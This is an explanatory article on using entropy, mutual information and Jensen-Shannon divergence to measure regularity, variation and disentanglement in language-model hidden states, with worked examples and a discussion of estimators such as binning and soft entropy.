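# Conditional entropy, mutual information and Jensen-Shannon divergence as measures of structure in neural network representations

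## Labels, hidden states and the information measures

Conditional entropy, mutual information and Jensen-Shannon divergence come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. Researchers use them to describe whether a neural network represents inputs of one kind close together, how widely those representations scatter, and whether it represents inputs of different kinds far apart. This work belongs to interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define as the attempt to find out what a model has learned and why it acts as it does, beyond recording its outputs. Barez and colleagues recount that in 1991 Elman followed the internal states of a small network from word to word by projecting them onto the directions in which they varied most. Information measures summarize such structure as a number instead of a picture,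 but the number is difficult to interpret.

### One token, two hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer then computes a new vector for each token from the previous layer's vectors. These intermediate vectors are called hidden states, or representations. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) analysed language models including OLMo2 32B, which computes 64 vectors for each token, one per layer, each containing 5,120 numbers.

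In "they tied the boat to the river bank" and "she paid the cheque into the bank", the token "bank" starts from the same entry in the model's table of token vectors. The layers then mix in information from the surrounding tokens, which differ, so the two hidden states differ as well. The trained network is deterministic, so the same sentence always yields the same vectors. The probabilities in the formulas below therefore come from the text. When a sentence containing "bank" is drawn at random from a large collection, the hidden state of "bank" is uncertain because its context is uncertain.

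A label is a known property of an input, and a label set is the collection of values that property can take. *Representations as Language* (Conklin and Smith, 2024) uses tokens, parts of speech and bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) as labels. In the phrase "the fine print", the last word has the token label "print", the part-of-speech label "noun" and the bigram label "fine print". Conklin and colleagues also allow labels such as the language of a text or whether people preferred a given response.

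A bigram label still applies to one vector at a time, but it covers fewer vectors. The hidden states of "bank" after "river" are a subset of all the hidden states of "bank", and a three-token label narrows the set further. In a model whose hidden states depend only on the text so far, a label consisting of that entire text would leave exactly one hidden state, so any scatter under a shorter label comes from the text the label leaves out.

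The analyst supplies the labels. The network receives token identities as input, but not categories such as "noun". A match between hidden states and parts of speech shows a correspondence with categories that grammarians devised, but not that the network uses those categories to compute anything. A poor match is also inconclusive, because the states may follow a property that the analyst did not label.

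### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

The measures are based on entropy, which Shannon (1948) introduced in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He treated the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem and considered only which message had been selected from a set of possible ones. The measures likewise reflect that "bank" and "loan" are different labels and how often each occurs, but not that both words relate to finance.

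Z denotes the hidden state and L the label. (Conklin and Smith write Y for hidden states, whereas Conklin and colleagues write Z and use Y for the model's output.) For now, we assume that the space of hidden states is divided into cells, so that each hidden state counts as one of a few discrete outcomes. For example, suppose "bank" and "loan" occur equally often. The hidden states for "bank" are split equally between cells A and B, and those for "loan" are split equally between B and C. Over all occurrences, cells A, B and C then have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

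Entropy is the average surprise of an outcome, where the surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log p:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural; one nat is about 1.44 bits. In the example, H(Z) = ¼·2 + ½·1 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of outcomes, when all are equally likely. Dividing the entropy by that maximum gives the normalised entropy, or efficiency, which here is 1.5/1.585 ≈ 0.95.

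Entropy and efficiency can rank the same two texts in opposite orders. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) gives the example of a document that repeats only the words "king" and "lear". Its entropy is 0.69 nats, far below that of the full text of *King Lear*, but its efficiency is the maximum of 1.0, against the play's 0.79, because it uses its two words equally often. Efficiency is a normalised value, so it measures how evenly a distribution fills the possible outcomes but not how many there are.

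Conditional entropy is the entropy that remains once the label is known, averaged over labels:

$$H(Z\mid L) = \sum_l p(l)\,H(Z\mid L=l)$$

Each of the two tokens spreads evenly over two cells, so each contributes 1 bit, and H(Z|L) = 1 bit.

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(L;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid L)$$

In this example, the mutual information is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so starting from the labels gives the same result. Without seeing the hidden state, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about which token it belongs to. A hidden state in cell A always belongs to "bank" and one in cell C always belongs to "loan", but in cell B, which holds half of all occurrences, the two tokens are equally likely. The remaining uncertainty H(L|Z) is therefore 0.5 bits, and the mutual information is again 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. Because H(L|Z) cannot be negative,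 mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the labels, which is 1 bit for two equally common labels, however elaborate the hidden states are.

Conklin illustrates these quantities on a small library of plays by Shakespeare and Marlowe and stories by Raymond Carver, with words as the outcomes and authors as the labels. The entropy of words is 7.16 nats over the whole library and 6.04 nats within Carver, a reduction of 1.12 nats. For Shakespeare the reduction is only 0.70 nats. Conklin points out that Carver's larger reduction may reflect the make-up of the library, most of which is some 400 years older than Carver, rather than a more predictable style. The same caution applies to hidden states, because their overall entropy depends on which texts the analyst ran through the network.

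The standard definition of conditional entropy weights each label by its probability, and Conklin and colleagues follow it. The thesis version for a label set gives every label the same weight, however rare. Suppose a token that makes up 90% of the text always lands in one cell, while a token that makes up the other 10% spreads evenly over four other cells. The overall entropy is 0.67 bits. The weighted conditional entropy is 0.2 bits, which leaves a mutual information of 0.47 bits. The unweighted average is 1 bit, and subtracting it gives −0.33 bits, but mutual information cannot be negative. Equal weights may be sensible for someone who cares about rare words, but the resulting average is not the standard conditional entropy.

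### Comparing clusters

To ask how far apart the hidden states of two labels lie, one needs a way to compare two distributions. The usual starting point is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

which is the extra surprise, on average, of someone who expects Q when the outcomes in fact follow P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is also lopsided. If P gives two cells the probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 and Q gives them 1/4 and 3/4, then D(P‖Q) is 0.208 bits and D(Q‖P) is 0.189 bits. For clusters of hidden states there is a worse problem. "Bank" puts half its occurrences in cell A, where "loan" never lands, so the formula divides by zero and the divergence of "bank" from "loan" is infinite. It would be infinite whether the tokens shared nearly all their cells or none, and well-separated clusters are exactly what the analyst hopes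 to find.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with their mixture M = ½(P + Q) instead of with the other. Software documentation such as infomeasure's *Jensen–Shannon Divergence (JSD)* gives it in two equivalent forms:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M) = H(M) - \tfrac12 H(P) - \tfrac12 H(Q)$$

For "bank" and "loan", the mixture is the overall distribution (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Each token's distribution diverges from it by 0.5 bits, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.5 bits. The entropy form gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits, the same subtraction that produced the mutual information. The two quantities are equal whenever the mixture weights are the label probabilities.

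Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric in P and Q. The mixture gives some probability to every cell that either distribution uses, so the divergence is always finite. For two equally weighted distributions, it ranges from 0 bits when they are identical to 1 bit when they do not overlap. Conklin also chose it because it extends to any number of distributions at once, each with its own weight. This avoids comparing tokens pair by pair, which would take about 1.25 billion comparisons for a vocabulary of 50,000.

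The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much two clusters overlap, not how far apart they are. It reaches its upper bound whenever the clusters share no cell, whether they are neighbours or at opposite ends of the space.

### Why the cells are needed

So far we have assumed that hidden states fall into discrete cells. In practice they are vectors of continuous numbers, and two occurrences of a token in different contexts almost never produce the same vector. If every distinct vector counted as its own outcome, a sample of 1,024 different hidden states would have an entropy of exactly 10 bits in any network, trained or untrained, and each vector would identify its label perfectly. Measuring entropy usefully therefore requires coarsening the vectors, by cutting each coordinate into intervals, clustering the vectors, or spreading each one over a set of reference directions.

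An obvious alternative is differential entropy, which replaces the sum with an integral over a probability density:

$$h(Z) = -\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz$$

The differential entropy of a quantity spread evenly over an interval of length a is log₂ a bits. For an interval half a metre long, this is −1 bit when the length is measured in metres and log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, when it is measured in centimetres. A negative amount of uncertainty is hard to interpret, and a value that depends on the choice of units is unsuitable for comparing networks. Doubling every coordinate of a 5,120-number hidden state would add 5,120 bits, even though the next layer could undo the doubling. Conklin and colleagues give this as their main reason for working with discrete outcomes. They also give a practical reason, which is that the distribution of hidden states is unknown. An analyst would first have to fit a density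 to them, which takes a lot of computation at scale and requires assumptions about the distribution's shape.

The first objection applies to entropies and conditional entropies on their own. It does not apply to mutual information, because a change of units shifts h(Z) and h(Z|L) by the same amount, which cancels in the difference. The second objection applies to all three.

Using discrete outcomes still leaves some arbitrariness, because the entropy of hidden states has meaning only relative to a particular way of dividing the space. The last instalment of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* treats the continuous case by dividing the continuum into small regions, computing as if the outcomes were discrete, and letting the regions shrink. With unlimited data, the mutual information between a label and a hidden state settles on a fixed value as the regions shrink, but the entropy of the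 hidden state does not. For example, a quantity spread evenly over ten equal cells has an entropy of about 3.3 bits, and the same quantity divided into a thousand equal cells has about 10.

### Three patterns in a mapping

Conklin describes a network as a mapping from labelled inputs to hidden states and distinguishes three patterns the mapping can contain, each with a counterpart in human language.

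In a one-to-one pattern, each label has its own hidden state, which is the same in every context. Conklin compares this with regularity in language, where the same meaning reliably takes the same form. In a one-to-many pattern, one label has different hidden states in different contexts, much as speakers can call the same animal a dog, a pup or a mutt. A function can't send one input to several outputs, but this pattern is possible because the label is only part of the input and the context supplies the rest. In a many-to-one pattern, different labels share a hidden state, as homonyms share a form, so the label can't be recovered from the state.

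In Conklin's analogy, the label corresponds to meaning and the hidden state to form. A network that gives the two senses of "bank" different hidden states therefore shows the one-to-many pattern that Conklin likens to synonymy, even though "bank" is a homonym in English. The counterpart of homonymy would be a network that gave "bank" and "loan" the same vector.

Real networks mix all three patterns, so Conklin asks how much of each is present. We can distinguish the pure cases with the measures above, provided we use more than one. The table shows the values in bits for two equally common tokens.

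| Pattern | Cells for "bank" | Cells for "loan" | $H(Z\mid L)$ | $H(L\mid Z)$ | $I(L;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | A | B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One-to-many | A or B | C or D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Many-to-one | A | A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed (the running example) | A or B | B or C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The conditional entropy H(Z|L) is zero both for a perfectly regular mapping and for a network that has collapsed every input to a single point. Mutual information distinguishes these two cases, but it is 1 bit in both of the first two rows because the hidden state determines the token in each, and it does not measure any further variation in the hidden state.

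## How regularity, variation and disentanglement are defined and related

No single measure distinguishes the pure patterns, so Conklin and Smith report variation (a conditional entropy), regularity (a mutual information) and disentanglement (a Jensen-Shannon divergence). These three measures capture only two properties of a network. If every formula uses the same label weights, regularity and disentanglement are the same number of bits divided by different constants, and variation is the rest of the hidden states' entropy. However, the published formulas do not all use the same weights, which leads to some odd results.

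### The formulas of 2024

For a set S of |S| labels, Conklin and Smith define variation as the plain average of the conditional entropies:

$$\text{variation}(Z,S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l\in S}H(Z\mid L=l)$$

Regularity is the average amount by which a label reduces the entropy:

$$\text{regularity}(Z,S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l\in S}\big[H(Z)-H(Z\mid L=l)\big]=H(Z)-\text{variation}(Z,S)$$

The second equality holds because H(Z) is the same for every label. Variation and regularity therefore add to H(Z). Conklin and Smith call regularity the inverse of variation, but one rises as the other falls only if H(Z) stays constant. If training draws all the hidden states together, H(Z) shrinks and both can fall at once.

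Dividing H(Z), variation and regularity by log N, where N is the number of bins, puts them on a common scale. Normalised variation and regularity still sum to normalised H(Z). In one experiment, the hidden states had a normalised entropy of 0.957, consisting of a variation of 0.850 and a regularity of 0.107 with respect to token labels.

Conklin and Smith compute H(Z) in these formulas by cutting each coordinate into bins separately, computing an entropy for each coordinate and averaging, rather than taking the entropy of the whole vector. This can miss structure that lies in combinations of coordinates. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, each either 0 or 1. "Bank" lands equally often on (0,0) and (1,1), and "loan" equally often on (0,1) and (1,0). The whole vector always identifies the token, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But each coordinate on its own is 0 half the time for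 both tokens, so the coordinate-wise regularity is zero. Conklin later adopted an estimate based on whole vectors or blocks of coordinates, which handles clusters of this kind better.

The 2024 version of disentanglement compares the hidden states of one label with those of all the other labels pooled together, and then averages over labels:

$$\text{disentanglement}(Z,l)=\mathrm{JSD}\big(P(Z\mid L=l)\,\|\,P(Z\mid L\neq l)\big)$$

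A token scores close to 1 if its hidden states fall in bins that rarely contain other tokens' hidden states, and 0 if the two distributions are identical.

### One divergence over all labels

Conklin keeps the 2024 formulas for variation and regularity but replaces the label-by-label comparisons with a single divergence over the whole label set:

$$\text{disentanglement}(Z,S)=\frac{H(M)-\sum_{l}p(l)\,H(Z\mid L=l)}{H(L)},\qquad M=\sum_{l}p(l)\,P(Z\mid L=l)$$

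This is faster to compute, and each label now counts in proportion to its frequency. Dividing by the label entropy H(L) keeps the result between 0 and 1. In an example with two equally weighted distributions, Conklin reports a divergence of 0.27, or 0.39 after dividing by ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), the entropy of two equally likely labels.

The two versions can give different values for the same hidden states. For example, if a vocabulary has 1,000 equally common tokens that occupy 500 bins, with two tokens in each bin, the tokens in a pair cannot be told apart by their hidden states. The 2024 measure is still 0.994, because only one in 999 of the pooled hidden states falls in any given token's bin. The 2025 measure is 0.90, because the hidden state identifies the pair, which provides log₂ 500, or 8.97, of the 9.97 bits needed to identify the token.

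Both scores are high even though each token is indistinguishable from one other token. High disentanglement for a large label set therefore doesn't rule out complete overlap between two particular labels. To find out whether a network separates "bank" from "loan", one has to compare those two directly.

### Why the divergence equals the mutual information

"Bank" and "loan" in the running example had a mutual information and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.5 bits each. The general proof is short. The mixture M gives bin z the probability

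$$\sum_l p(l)\,p(z\mid l)=p(z)$$

which is just the overall probability of that bin, so M and P(Z) are the same distribution. Substituting H(Z) for H(M) gives

$$\mathrm{JSD}=H(Z)-\sum_l p(l)\,H(Z\mid L=l)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid L)=I(L;Z)$$

The version of the divergence written with Kullback-Leibler terms leads to the same place:

$$\sum_l p(l)\sum_z p(z\mid l)\log\frac{p(z\mid l)}{p(z)}=-\sum_l p(l)\,H(Z\mid L=l)-\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)=I(L;Z)$$

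Conklin notes the identity when introducing the divergence, and it holds exactly for any number of labels and bins. If an analyst uses probability weights throughout and applies the same labels, text and bins to a series of networks, regularity and disentanglement will be perfectly correlated across those networks. This correlation follows from the algebra, so it is not evidence that predictable networks also separate their inputs well.

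The proof requires each hidden state to carry exactly one label from the set. If the labels cover only part of the data, M describes that part, and the divergence equals the mutual information within it. In Conklin's library example, the mixture of all three authors is the word distribution of the whole library, but the mixture leaves out the third author when Conklin compares Shakespeare with Marlowe alone (0.53) or with Carver alone (0.58). Bigram labels also leave out a small part of the data, because the first token of a text has no predecessor.

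With probability weights throughout, the three normalised measures are

$$\text{variation}=\frac{H(Z\mid L)}{\log N},\qquad \text{regularity}=\frac{I(L;Z)}{\log N},\qquad \text{disentanglement}=\frac{I(L;Z)}{H(L)}$$

Regularity cannot exceed H(L)/log N, because the mutual information is at most the label entropy. Conklin and colleagues measure how much hidden states reflect whether people preferred a response. There are only two such labels, so their entropy is at most 1 bit, while the 100 reference directions in the estimate allow up to 6.64 bits. Regularity therefore can't be higher than 0.15 in any network. A value of 0.05 would be a third of the maximum, even though it would look negligible next to a normalised entropy of 0.9.

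Disentanglement has the opposite problem when there are many labels. The words in Conklin's library have an entropy of 7.16 nats. Suppose those words were the labels and 50 reference points described the hidden states, as in most of Conklin's experiments. The entropy of the hidden states, and therefore the mutual information, would be at most ln 50, or 3.91 nats. Disentanglement could not exceed 3.91/7.16, or 0.55, even if the network separated the words perfectly.

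### A worked example with four bins

Suppose token A makes up three quarters of a text and token B the remaining quarter, so that H(L) = 0.811 bits. There are four bins, so log N is 2 bits. At first A spreads evenly over bins 1 and 2, and B evenly over bins 3 and 4. The bins then have probabilities 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, which gives

$$H(Z)=2\cdot\tfrac38\log_2\tfrac83+2\cdot\tfrac18\log_2 8=1.811\text{ bits}$$

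Each token has a conditional entropy of 1 bit, which leaves a mutual information of 0.811 bits. This equals the label entropy because every bin belongs to only one token. Disentanglement is 0.811/0.811 = 1, regularity is 0.811/2 = 0.406 and variation is 1/2 = 0.5.

If B moves to bins 2 and 3, it shares bin 2 with A. The bin probabilities become 3/8, 1/2, 1/8 and 0, and H(Z) falls to 1.406 bits. The conditional entropies don't change, because each token still spreads evenly over two bins. The mutual information is now 0.406 bits, and disentanglement is 0.5. The table shows two more arrangements.

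| Bins of A | Bins of B | $H(Z)$, bits | $I(L;Z)$, bits | Variation | Regularity | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 1.811 | 0.811 | 0.5 | 0.406 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 1.406 | 0.406 | 0.5 | 0.203 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0 | 0.406 | 1 |

Across the first three rows, the clusters increasingly overlap without changing size. Variation stays at 0.5, while regularity and disentanglement fall together to zero. In the last row, each cluster shrinks to a single bin. Variation drops to zero, and the other two measures are the same as in the first row.

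The name "regularity" fits the last row poorly. Each token now has one fixed representation, which is the one-to-one mapping the word is meant to describe, and Conklin and Smith say that regularity reaches its maximum when the label fully determines the representation. Yet regularity is 0.406, no higher than when each token's representation varied between two bins. This is the highest value possible in this example, because the entropy of the two labels is only 0.811 bits. Variation does differ between the two cases.

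Regularity also depends on how common the labels are. If A and B were equally frequent in the first arrangement, the mutual information would rise to 1 bit and regularity to 0.5, even though both tokens would land in the same places as before. Disentanglement would still be 1, because the label entropy would rise too.

### Equal weights and probability weights

In the first three rows of the table, both tokens have the same conditional entropy, so the average is 1 bit however we weight them. The weights don't affect the last row either. But real labels have clusters of different sizes, so the weights do affect the average.

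In the earlier case, token A makes up 90% of the text and always lands in bin 1. If the rarer token B instead spreads evenly over all four bins, including A's, the bin probabilities are 0.925, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025, and H(Z) is 0.503 bits. As before, the conditional entropies are 0 bits for A and 2 bits for B, which average 0.2 bits with probability weights and 1 bit with equal weights. Subtracting these averages from H(Z) gives a mutual information of 0.303 bits, but a regularity of −0.497 bits under the 2024 and 2025 formulas, or −0.25 after normalisation.

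The formulas in Conklin give conflicting results in this case. Disentanglement is 0.303/0.469 = 0.65, which suggests that the tokens are fairly well separated, but regularity is negative. Regularity uses equal weights and disentanglement uses probabilities as weights, so the two formulas no longer contain the same average, and the identity from the previous pages fails.

The value is negative because H(Z) is computed from the actual text, in which A dominates, whereas the plain average treats A and B as equally common. An analyst who wants rare tokens to count as much as frequent ones can weight the tokens equally in both terms. The equal mixture of A and B has probabilities 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125 and an entropy of 1.549 bits. Subtracting 1 bit leaves 0.549 bits, which can never be negative because it is the mutual information in a text where the two tokens are equally frequent.

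Equal-weight regularity is too low when rare labels have the wider clusters, as here, and too high when frequent labels do. It is probably too high for much ordinary text. A common word occurs in many contexts, which tends to spread out its hidden states. Many other words occur only once in the sample. Each of these has one hidden state, so under ordinary binning its measured entropy is zero and it contributes the whole of H(Z) to the average. Some of this inflation is estimation error, but equal weighting makes it worse by giving a word seen once as much weight as "the".

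To see how much the weights matter, Conklin and colleagues calculated the training curves of three OLMo2 models, with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using both kinds of weights. Both showed the same overall pattern, in which the representations expanded early in training and then slowly compressed. This is some evidence that the shape of the older results doesn't depend on the weights, at least for this family of models. Values from 2024 and 2026 still can't be compared, because the weights, the entropy estimate and the networks all differ.

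| | Conklin and Smith | Conklin | Conklin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of conditional entropies | Equal weights | Equal weights | Probability weights |
| Separation of labels | Each label against the rest, then an average | One divergence over all labels, divided by $H(L)$ | Mutual information only |
| Entropy of the hidden state | Average over single coordinates | Reference points, averaged over layers or blocks of coordinates | Reference points, averaged over layers |

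Even with the right weights, mutual information can be divided among individual labels in more than one way. Conklin reports the entropy reduction, H(Z) − H(Z|L=l), for each author in the library. Another option is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the label's distribution from the overall one. In the example just given, the entropy reduction is 0.50 bits for A and −1.50 bits for B, while the divergence is 0.11 bits for A and 2.02 bits for B. Both pairs have the same probability-weighted average, 0.303 bits, but they rank the tokens in opposite orders. A's hidden state is easier to predict, while B's hidden states differ more from the overall distribution. Which tokens a network "encodes best" therefore depends on which measure is used.

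### Nested labels and the residual

Token, bigram and trigram labels nest inside each other: anyone who knows the bigram also knows the token. Write x₀ for the current token and x₁ for the one before it. Subtracting conditional entropies in stages gives

$$I(Z;x_0,x_1)=\underbrace{H(Z)-H(Z\mid x_0)}_{I(Z;x_0)}+\underbrace{H(Z\mid x_0)-H(Z\mid x_0,x_1)}_{I(Z;x_1\mid x_0)}$$

The middle terms cancel, which gives the chain rule for mutual information. The last term is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much learning the previous token reduces our uncertainty about the hidden state when we already know the current token. With probability weights it cannot be negative, because extra knowledge never raises entropy on average. A third token adds another term of the same kind.

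Conklin uses this to work out what share of the hidden states' entropy each width of context accounts for. The information proportion of a label set is its regularity minus the regularity of the next coarser set, divided by H(Z):

$$\text{proportion}(Z,S)=\frac{\text{regularity}(Z,S)-\text{regularity}(Z,S_{\text{coarser}})}{H(Z)}$$

For tokens there is no coarser set, so nothing is subtracted. Conklin and colleagues compute the same shares from conditional mutual information with probability weights. Whatever even the finest labels leave unexplained is the residual. The text of Conklin's thesis describes it as the entropy of the space minus the regularity of the finest label set, divided by the entropy of the space:

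$$\text{residual}=\frac{H(Z)-I(Z;L_{\text{finest}})}{H(Z)}=\frac{H(Z\mid L_{\text{finest}})}{H(Z)}$$

The equation printed beside that description omits the subtraction, so it gives the explained share instead of the unexplained one. The equation in *Learning is Forgetting* includes the subtraction but omits the division, so it gives an amount of entropy instead of a proportion. The definition in words is the sensible one because the shares and the residual add up to 1 only under that definition.

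In the first arrangement, A is in bins 1 and 2 and B is in bins 3 and 4. Suppose each token follows "the" half the time and "a" the other half. A always lands in bin 1 after "the" and in bin 2 after "a". The previous word makes no difference to where B lands. The token label accounts for 0.811 of the 1.811 bits, a share of 0.45. Knowing the previous word removes A's remaining bit of uncertainty but none of B's, so it adds 0.75 bits, or 0.41. B's remaining uncertainty contributes the other 0.25 bits, or 0.14. The three shares add up to 1. The equation printed in Conklin would give a residual of 0.86.

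Equal weights distort these shares too. This example has four bigrams, two with a conditional entropy of 0 and two with 1 bit. Their plain average is 0.5 bits, so the bigram share and the residual would both be 0.28. Equal weights can also make a share negative. Suppose one token has three different predecessors and spreads evenly over four bins after each of them, while another token has a single bin and a single predecessor. The average conditional entropy is 1 bit over the two tokens but 1.5 bits over the four bigrams, because the first token enters the bigram average three times. Knowing the previous word therefore appears to increase the uncertainty by half a bit, although it actually has no effect.

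The subtraction may also explain a discrepancy in Conklin and Smith. On SLOG, a dataset for turning sentences into formal expressions of their meaning, they report a variation of 0.850 for tokens and 0.754 for bigrams. By their formula, the regularity for bigrams should be 0.957 − 0.754 = 0.203, but they report 0.097. That is almost exactly the difference between the two variations, 0.096, and the values for their other dataset fit the same pattern. The reported figure therefore appears to be the information bigrams add beyond tokens. If it were ordinary regularity, bigrams would give slightly less information about the hidden states than tokens do, which is impossible with probability weights because every bigram label includes the token.

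A large residual can have sources other than noise in the hidden states. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the residual they measured reflects the rest of the context window, which extends to 512 tokens. Estimates that spread each hidden state over several reference points also increase the residual, because the spreading adds uncertainty that no label can remove.

### What depends on the choice of labels

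These values all describe a pairing of hidden states with labels, so changing the labels can change them. Suppose an analyst splits A's occurrences in the first arrangement into A1 and A2 by tossing a coin. The tosses are independent of the hidden states, so the mutual information stays at 0.811 bits, but the label entropy rises to 1.561 bits and disentanglement drops from 1 to 0.52. Regularity and variation don't change.

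At the other extreme, an analyst could use the entire text so far as the label. With discrete bins, variation and the residual would be zero and mutual information would equal H(Z), whether or not the network was trained. Making labels finer never lowers mutual information, so a higher value for trigrams than for tokens is not in itself a finding. The informative comparisons are between networks or stages of training, using the same labels and text.

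Correlated labels cause a different difficulty. Suppose a network sorts words only by frequency, with common words in bin 1 and rare words in bin 2. Half of the words in the text are nouns, 90% of the nouns are rare, and 90% of the other words are common. The mutual information between the hidden state and the label "noun or not" is then 0.53 bits, more than half the maximum, although the network doesn't use grammar to sort words. Once we know whether a word is common, the noun label gives no further information about the hidden state. An analyst who hadn't thought to measure frequency couldn't discover this from the 0.53 bits alone.

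The chain rule doesn't settle which label deserves the shared information, because we can apply it in either order:

$$I(Z;L_1,L_2)=I(Z;L_1)+I(Z;L_2\mid L_1)=I(Z;L_2)+I(Z;L_1\mid L_2)$$

The analysis assigns any information that two labels share to whichever label comes first. Suppose "bank" always follows "river" and "loan" always follows "student" in a text, and the network puts the hidden states for "bank" and "loan" in separate bins. Starting with the current token, as Conklin does both alone and with colleagues, assigns all the information to the current token and none to the previous one. Starting with the previous token reverses this result, even though the hidden states are the same. Neighbouring words in ordinary text only partly predict each other, so the effect is weaker, but some of the information assigned to the token could equally be due to its context.

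Two labels can also be informative together even when neither is informative alone. Suppose the four combinations of singular and plural subjects and verbs are equally common in a test set, so half the sentences contain agreement errors. Suppose also that a network's hidden state at the verb takes one value when the subject and verb agree and another when they don't. Knowing the number of only the subject or only the verb gives no information about the hidden state, but knowing both determines it, so the pair has one bit of mutual information with it. Measuring each label separately would give zero both times, even though the network had learned to detect agreement.

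## Estimators tested where the answer is known

The formulas for regularity, variation and disentanglement assume that the probability of each cell is known. In practice, an analyst has to choose the cells and estimate their probabilities from a sample, and both steps introduce errors. Coarse cells group different hidden states together, which lowers the mutual information with a label. Small samples tend to raise it, because a label that occurs only a few times can appear concentrated in a few cells by chance. The two errors need not cancel. Researchers measure them by running an estimator on artificial data whose entropy they can calculate exactly.

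### From vectors to discrete outcomes

Conklin and Smith estimate the entropy of each coordinate by dividing the range between its smallest and largest sampled values into m intervals of equal width and counting the hidden states in each. Because the sample sets the range, one extreme value can distort the estimate. Suppose 1,000 hidden states have values between −1 and 1 on some coordinate, and one more has the value 99. With 50 intervals, each is about 2 units wide, and the first contains all 1,000 values. The estimated entropy is then about 0.01 bits, however those values are distributed between −1 and 1.

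Putting the observed frequencies straight into the entropy formula gives the plug-in estimate, which is too low on average. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If we toss it twice, the tosses agree half the time, which gives a measured entropy of 0 bits, and differ half the time, which gives 1 bit. The average is only 0.5 bits. Conklin and Smith reduce this error with the Miller-Madow correction:

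$$\hat H_{\text{MM}}=\hat H+\frac{K-1}{2n}\ \text{nats}$$

Here n is the number of observations and K is the number of cells that contain at least one. For two tosses, the correction adds nothing when they agree and 0.25 nats (0.36 bits) when they differ, so the average rises to 0.68 bits. For ten tosses, the corrected average is within 0.01 bits of the true value.

Binning whole vectors would preserve combinations of coordinates. A vector of 16 numbers becomes a string of 16 symbols, and each distinct string counts as an outcome. The side effects of this method later became central to a dispute about compression in small classifiers. The method is impractical for large models. One 512-token text produces about 168 million numbers in OLMo2 32B, and Conklin and colleagues point out that binning with 50 intervals multiplies the memory needed by 50. Even with unlimited memory, a hidden state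 of 5,120 numbers could take 50^5,120 different strings, so virtually every hidden state in a layer would have a string of its own.

Clustering with k-means uses far fewer cells and fits them to the data. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each cluster is then one outcome, with a probability equal to its share of the vectors. Conklin and colleagues recount that Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) chose clustering in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* because binning whole vectors was infeasible even for six layers with vectors of 512 numbers. For OLMo2 32B, an analyst would have to run the clustering 9,600 times, once for each of 64 layers at each of 150 stages of training.

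Conklin designed soft entropy to avoid this cost. The method first divides each hidden state z by its length, which leaves a vector of length 1 that keeps only the direction. It then draws m random reference directions, by filling each with independent draws from a normal distribution and rescaling it to length 1. The cosine of the angle between the hidden state and a reference direction measures how closely they align. A softmax function turns the m cosines into weights that add up to 1:

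$$q_i(z)=\frac{\exp(\cos(z,w_i)/\varepsilon)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(\cos(z,w_j)/\varepsilon)}$$

The temperature ε controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest directions. Averaging the weights over all hidden states in a layer gives a distribution over the m directions, and the entropy of this distribution is H(Z). Averaging only over the hidden states with a given label gives a distribution whose entropy is the conditional entropy for that label. Conklin and colleagues repeat this for every layer and average the results. The reference directions don't depend on the data, so one pass through the text is enough.

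For example, suppose three reference directions lie 120° apart in a plane, and a hidden state points along the first. The cosines are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1, the weights are about 0.69, 0.15 and 0.15. At a temperature of 0.1, the first direction has more than 99.9% of the weight. If every hidden state were identical to this one, the true entropy would be zero, but the soft entropy would be 1.20 bits at a temperature of 1 and almost zero at 0.1. Lowering the temperature doesn't always help, because a hidden state halfway between two reference directions divides its weight equally between them at any temperature and so contributes at least 1 bit.

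We can treat the weights as the probabilities of picking each reference direction at random. The pick depends only on the hidden state, so it contains no information about the label that the hidden state lacks. With unlimited data, the soft mutual information is therefore never higher than the true value. The same is true of bins and clusters, so an estimate above the true value must come from limited data.

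### Setting the temperature

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine has a typical size of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, which is about 0.016 when d is 4,096. At a temperature of 1, the softmax would turn such small cosines into almost equal weights, and every hidden state would appear spread evenly over the whole space.

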